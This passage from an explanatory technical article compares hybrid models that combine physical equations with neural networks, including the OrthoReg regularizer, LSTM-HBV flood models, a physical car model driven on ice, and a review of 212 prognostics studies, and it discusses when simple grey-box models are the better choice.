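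The guarantee does not cover the effect of sunshine, which is an input to the neural network. If the heating came on at the same time every morning, the network could also learn part of the warming as an effect of the time of day, and the heater's coefficient would then be too small.

### Keeping the network from replacing the physics

In any hybrid that adds a flexible network to a physical equation, the network can end up fitting part of what the equation should describe. Suppose that, for y between −1 and 1, the equation in a spring model supplies 80% of a cubic force y³ and a tanh network supplies the other 20%. The sum is correct in that range. At y = 2 the true force is 8, but the equation gives 6.4. If the network has leveled off at 0.2, the total is only 6.6.

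*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) studies this problem in models whose physical terms are selected from a library of candidates, such as y, y³ and sin y. Training usually penalizes both the terms' weights, so that the model uses few terms, and the size of the network's output. The first penalty makes the weights too small, and the network makes up part of the difference. Suppose the true system is the sum of two independent library terms, each with a weight of 1. With penalty strengths of 0.2 on the weights and 1 on the network, the best solution gives each term a weight of 0.8 and the network contributes another 0.1 of each, even though the library could represent the whole system.

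OrthoReg replaces the penalty on the network's size with a penalty on its overlap with the library. If g is the network's output, φⱼ a library term and wⱼ its weight, training minimizes

prediction error + μ Σ |wⱼ| + λ Σ (average of g × φⱼ)²

The average over the training data is large if the network's output rises and falls with a library term, so the penalty pushes the network toward effects that the library cannot express. A larger λ leaves less overlap between the network and the library.

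Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on a simulated pendulum with three forces missing from the library. It found the correct physical terms much more reliably than an ordinary hybrid. In one test outside the training conditions, its error in the predicted rate of change was more than 100 times smaller than the hybrid's. But on familiar data, its error in the predicted motion was about 12 times as large as the hybrid's. In another unfamiliar test, neither model was useful. The errors in the predicted motion were 1.01 for OrthoReg and 1.07 for the hybrid, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

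The second main test used a Duffing oscillator with two resting positions. The researchers trained the models on motion around one position and tested them around the other. OrthoReg's average error was 4.9, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary hybrid and 11.0 for a model without a network. All three did worse than predicting zero. OrthoReg's error varied much less than the ordinary hybrid's, with a standard deviation of 0.35 compared with 6.2. When the researchers changed the oscillator's parameters instead, the differences between the methods were no larger than chance could explain.

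These tests provide stronger evidence that OrthoReg recovers physical terms than that it makes accurate long predictions. Neither system had control inputs, so the tests provide no evidence about input-pattern shift. Richter and Kilbertus report that the benefit shrinks when the data are noisy or when the missing forces closely resemble the library terms.

### Letting a network set physical parameters

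In the third design, the physical equation makes the prediction and the network only chooses its parameters. For the heated box, this could be

x(t+1) = (1 − k(t))x(t) + m(t)u(t)

At each step, the network sets the heat loss k and the heater's effect m within limits the engineer chooses, such as 0.05 to 0.2 for k and 0.5 to 1.5 for m. Even with unfamiliar inputs, it cannot give the box perfect insulation or make the heater's term negative.

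Even so, more heat can lower the predicted temperature if the network receives the heater command as an input. Suppose the box is at x = 10, and the network sets k to 0.05 when the heater is off and 0.2 when it is on, with m = 1. The model predicts 9.5 with the heater off and 8 + 1 = 9 with it on. Both parameters are plausible, but the response has the wrong sign. To guarantee the correct sign, the engineer would have to exclude the heater command and every measurement that depends on it from the network's inputs.

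The hybrid river models that combine an LSTM with HBV use this design. HBV's equations account for all the water that enters the model, whatever parameters the LSTM sets. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* tests whether this helps with extreme floods. The researchers trained an LSTM and a hybrid, each on 531 US catchments at once, and fitted a standalone HBV model to each catchment separately. As in Frame and colleagues' test, the training data excluded years with floods rarer than a five-year flood.

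Over the whole test period, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM also had slightly smaller errors on flood peaks with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid performed about equally, and the differences between them were smaller than those between training runs with different random starting values. All the models had errors close to 60% on the rarest floods.

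The hybrid had a clearer advantage in a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest. The LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm a day, and seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors in this group had floods above that ceiling. Leaving the largest floods out of the training data probably lowered the ceiling, so the LSTM might do better in normal use. The hybrid has no such ceiling, but it still underestimated the most extreme flows.

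### A physical car model on ice

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, compared building physics into a model with widening its training data. They trained models of a car on eight hours of driving in a detailed simulator. In one, a network set the tire and engine parameters of a physical vehicle model within plausible limits, while another was a transformer without physical equations. On asphalt, the physical model's error in predicting the car's position one second ahead was 0.33 m, and the transformer's was 0.21 m.

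The researchers then trained driving policies inside the learned models and ran the policies in the simulator. On a dry track, the policy from the physical model steered most smoothly, even though the transformer had predicted the car's motion more accurately. The table shows how far each policy drove on a track with patches of ice before losing control.

| Learned model | Surfaces in policy training | Share of track completed |
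|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Asphalt | 29.6% |
| Physical model with learned correction | Asphalt | 40.4% |
| Physical model with learned correction | Asphalt and ice | 83.4% |
| Transformer | Asphalt | 19.0% |
| Transformer | Asphalt and ice | 58.7% |

Physical structure helped with either kind of training, but adding ice helped more. The standard deviations over the ten runs were 13 to 26 percentage points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The test also measures policy quality, which depends on more than the model's prediction error.

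### A review of 212 studies

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) systematically reviews 212 studies that used physical knowledge to detect faults in machines or predict their remaining life. For every type of method, studies reported better accuracy than conventional models. But few studies compared the full model with the same model without the physics. Many compared it with a much simpler model, so the improvement could have come from a larger network or more careful tuning.

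The evidence on unfamiliar conditions was even weaker. Most tests presented as evidence of generalization used conditions within the range of the training data. Braun and colleagues found that studies almost never directly tested genuinely new conditions, machines or environments.

Some gains may come from extra data rather than from physical structure. Suppose an engineer has recordings of a box between 20 and 30 °C and adds simulated data up to 40 °C. A network trained on both may do well at 35 °C, but that temperature is now inside its training range. The engineer can test the value of the simulated data by comparing this network with one trained only on the recordings. To test whether a model with physical structure extrapolates better than one without it, the engineer has to train both on the same simulated data or test them above 40 °C.

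Braun and colleagues also warn that test data can leak into the physical part of a model. They cite Abiria and colleagues, who fitted the constants of two fatigue laws to the complete data set before setting some of it aside for testing. The physical model therefore contained information about the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage over the purely learned models.

About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings, for which good equations and public data already exist, so the criticism does not apply equally to every field. The bedroom study included a version without the physical part, and the flood study tested flows rarer than those in training. But in the greenhouse study the hybrid had an extra input, and in the Padua simulations the "real" building followed heat-balance equations similar to those in the grey-box models.

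### When wrong physics does harm

A physical equation built into a model can prevent it from making the right prediction. In dry parts of the United States, heavy rain can run straight off the ground into a river. HBV has no direct path for this water and sends all of it through stores that release it gradually, so the predicted flood peak is too low. The LSTM usually did better than the hybrid in these catchments. The hybrid's network could partly compensate by changing HBV's parameters, but during intense rain one parameter reached the limit of its permitted range.

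Exact conservation can also worsen the effect of measurement errors. During two extreme floods in Oregon, the river carried more water than the recorded rainfall supplied. The gauges may have missed some rain, or more snow may have melted than HBV simulated. A model that conserves water cannot make up for rain missing from its input, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct a consistent gauge error.

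A constraint on the sign of an input's effect can also be wrong. A fan that brings in outdoor air cools a greenhouse on a cold day and warms it on a hot one, so a model constrained to predict that the fan always cools would be wrong on hot days. Multiplying the airflow by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, as the greenhouse equation does, gives the correct sign in both cases.

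Partly correct physics can also create false confidence. Braun and colleagues point out that a prediction may obey every rule built into the model while an effect outside those rules dominates. Constraints make the model look more certain by narrowing the range of possible predictions, which is dangerous if the constraints no longer hold. The reviewed studies hardly tested how physical constraints affect estimates of uncertainty.

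### When a simple grey-box model is the better choice

A grey-box model is often the better choice when the main heat flows are known, data are scarce and the control pattern will change. In the Padua simulations, such models needed only three to seven days of data and lost much less accuracy than the LSTM under the new schedule. In the Swiss bedroom, the simple grey-box model was also more accurate one hour ahead. For a controller that measures the temperature and replans every few minutes, accuracy one hour ahead may matter more than accuracy three days ahead.

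An engineer can also check a grey-box model's few parameters individually. A heat capacity far below that of the air in the room is clearly wrong, whereas a single LSTM weight has no physical meaning to check. Di Natale and colleagues note that researchers usually choose grey-box building models with two capacitances, because more complicated ones are harder to fit and may generalize less well.

River modelling provides some further support for small models. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compares conventional river models with more flexible networks made from the same water-conserving units. The two approaches led to the same structure in only 173 of 513 catchments, but both used one or two state variables in 386. The extra flexibility changed the selected structure much more than the overall accuracy.

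A simple model is less accurate when it leaves out important effects. In the 100 centrally heated apartment buildings, the commercial grey-box model had almost twice the error of the ordinary LSTM over one heating season.

An engineer can start with the grey-box model and test it on a heating schedule that was not in its training data. If the errors follow a pattern, such as being largest on sunny afternoons, the engineer can use that pattern to work out what a learned correction would have to add and which data it would need.
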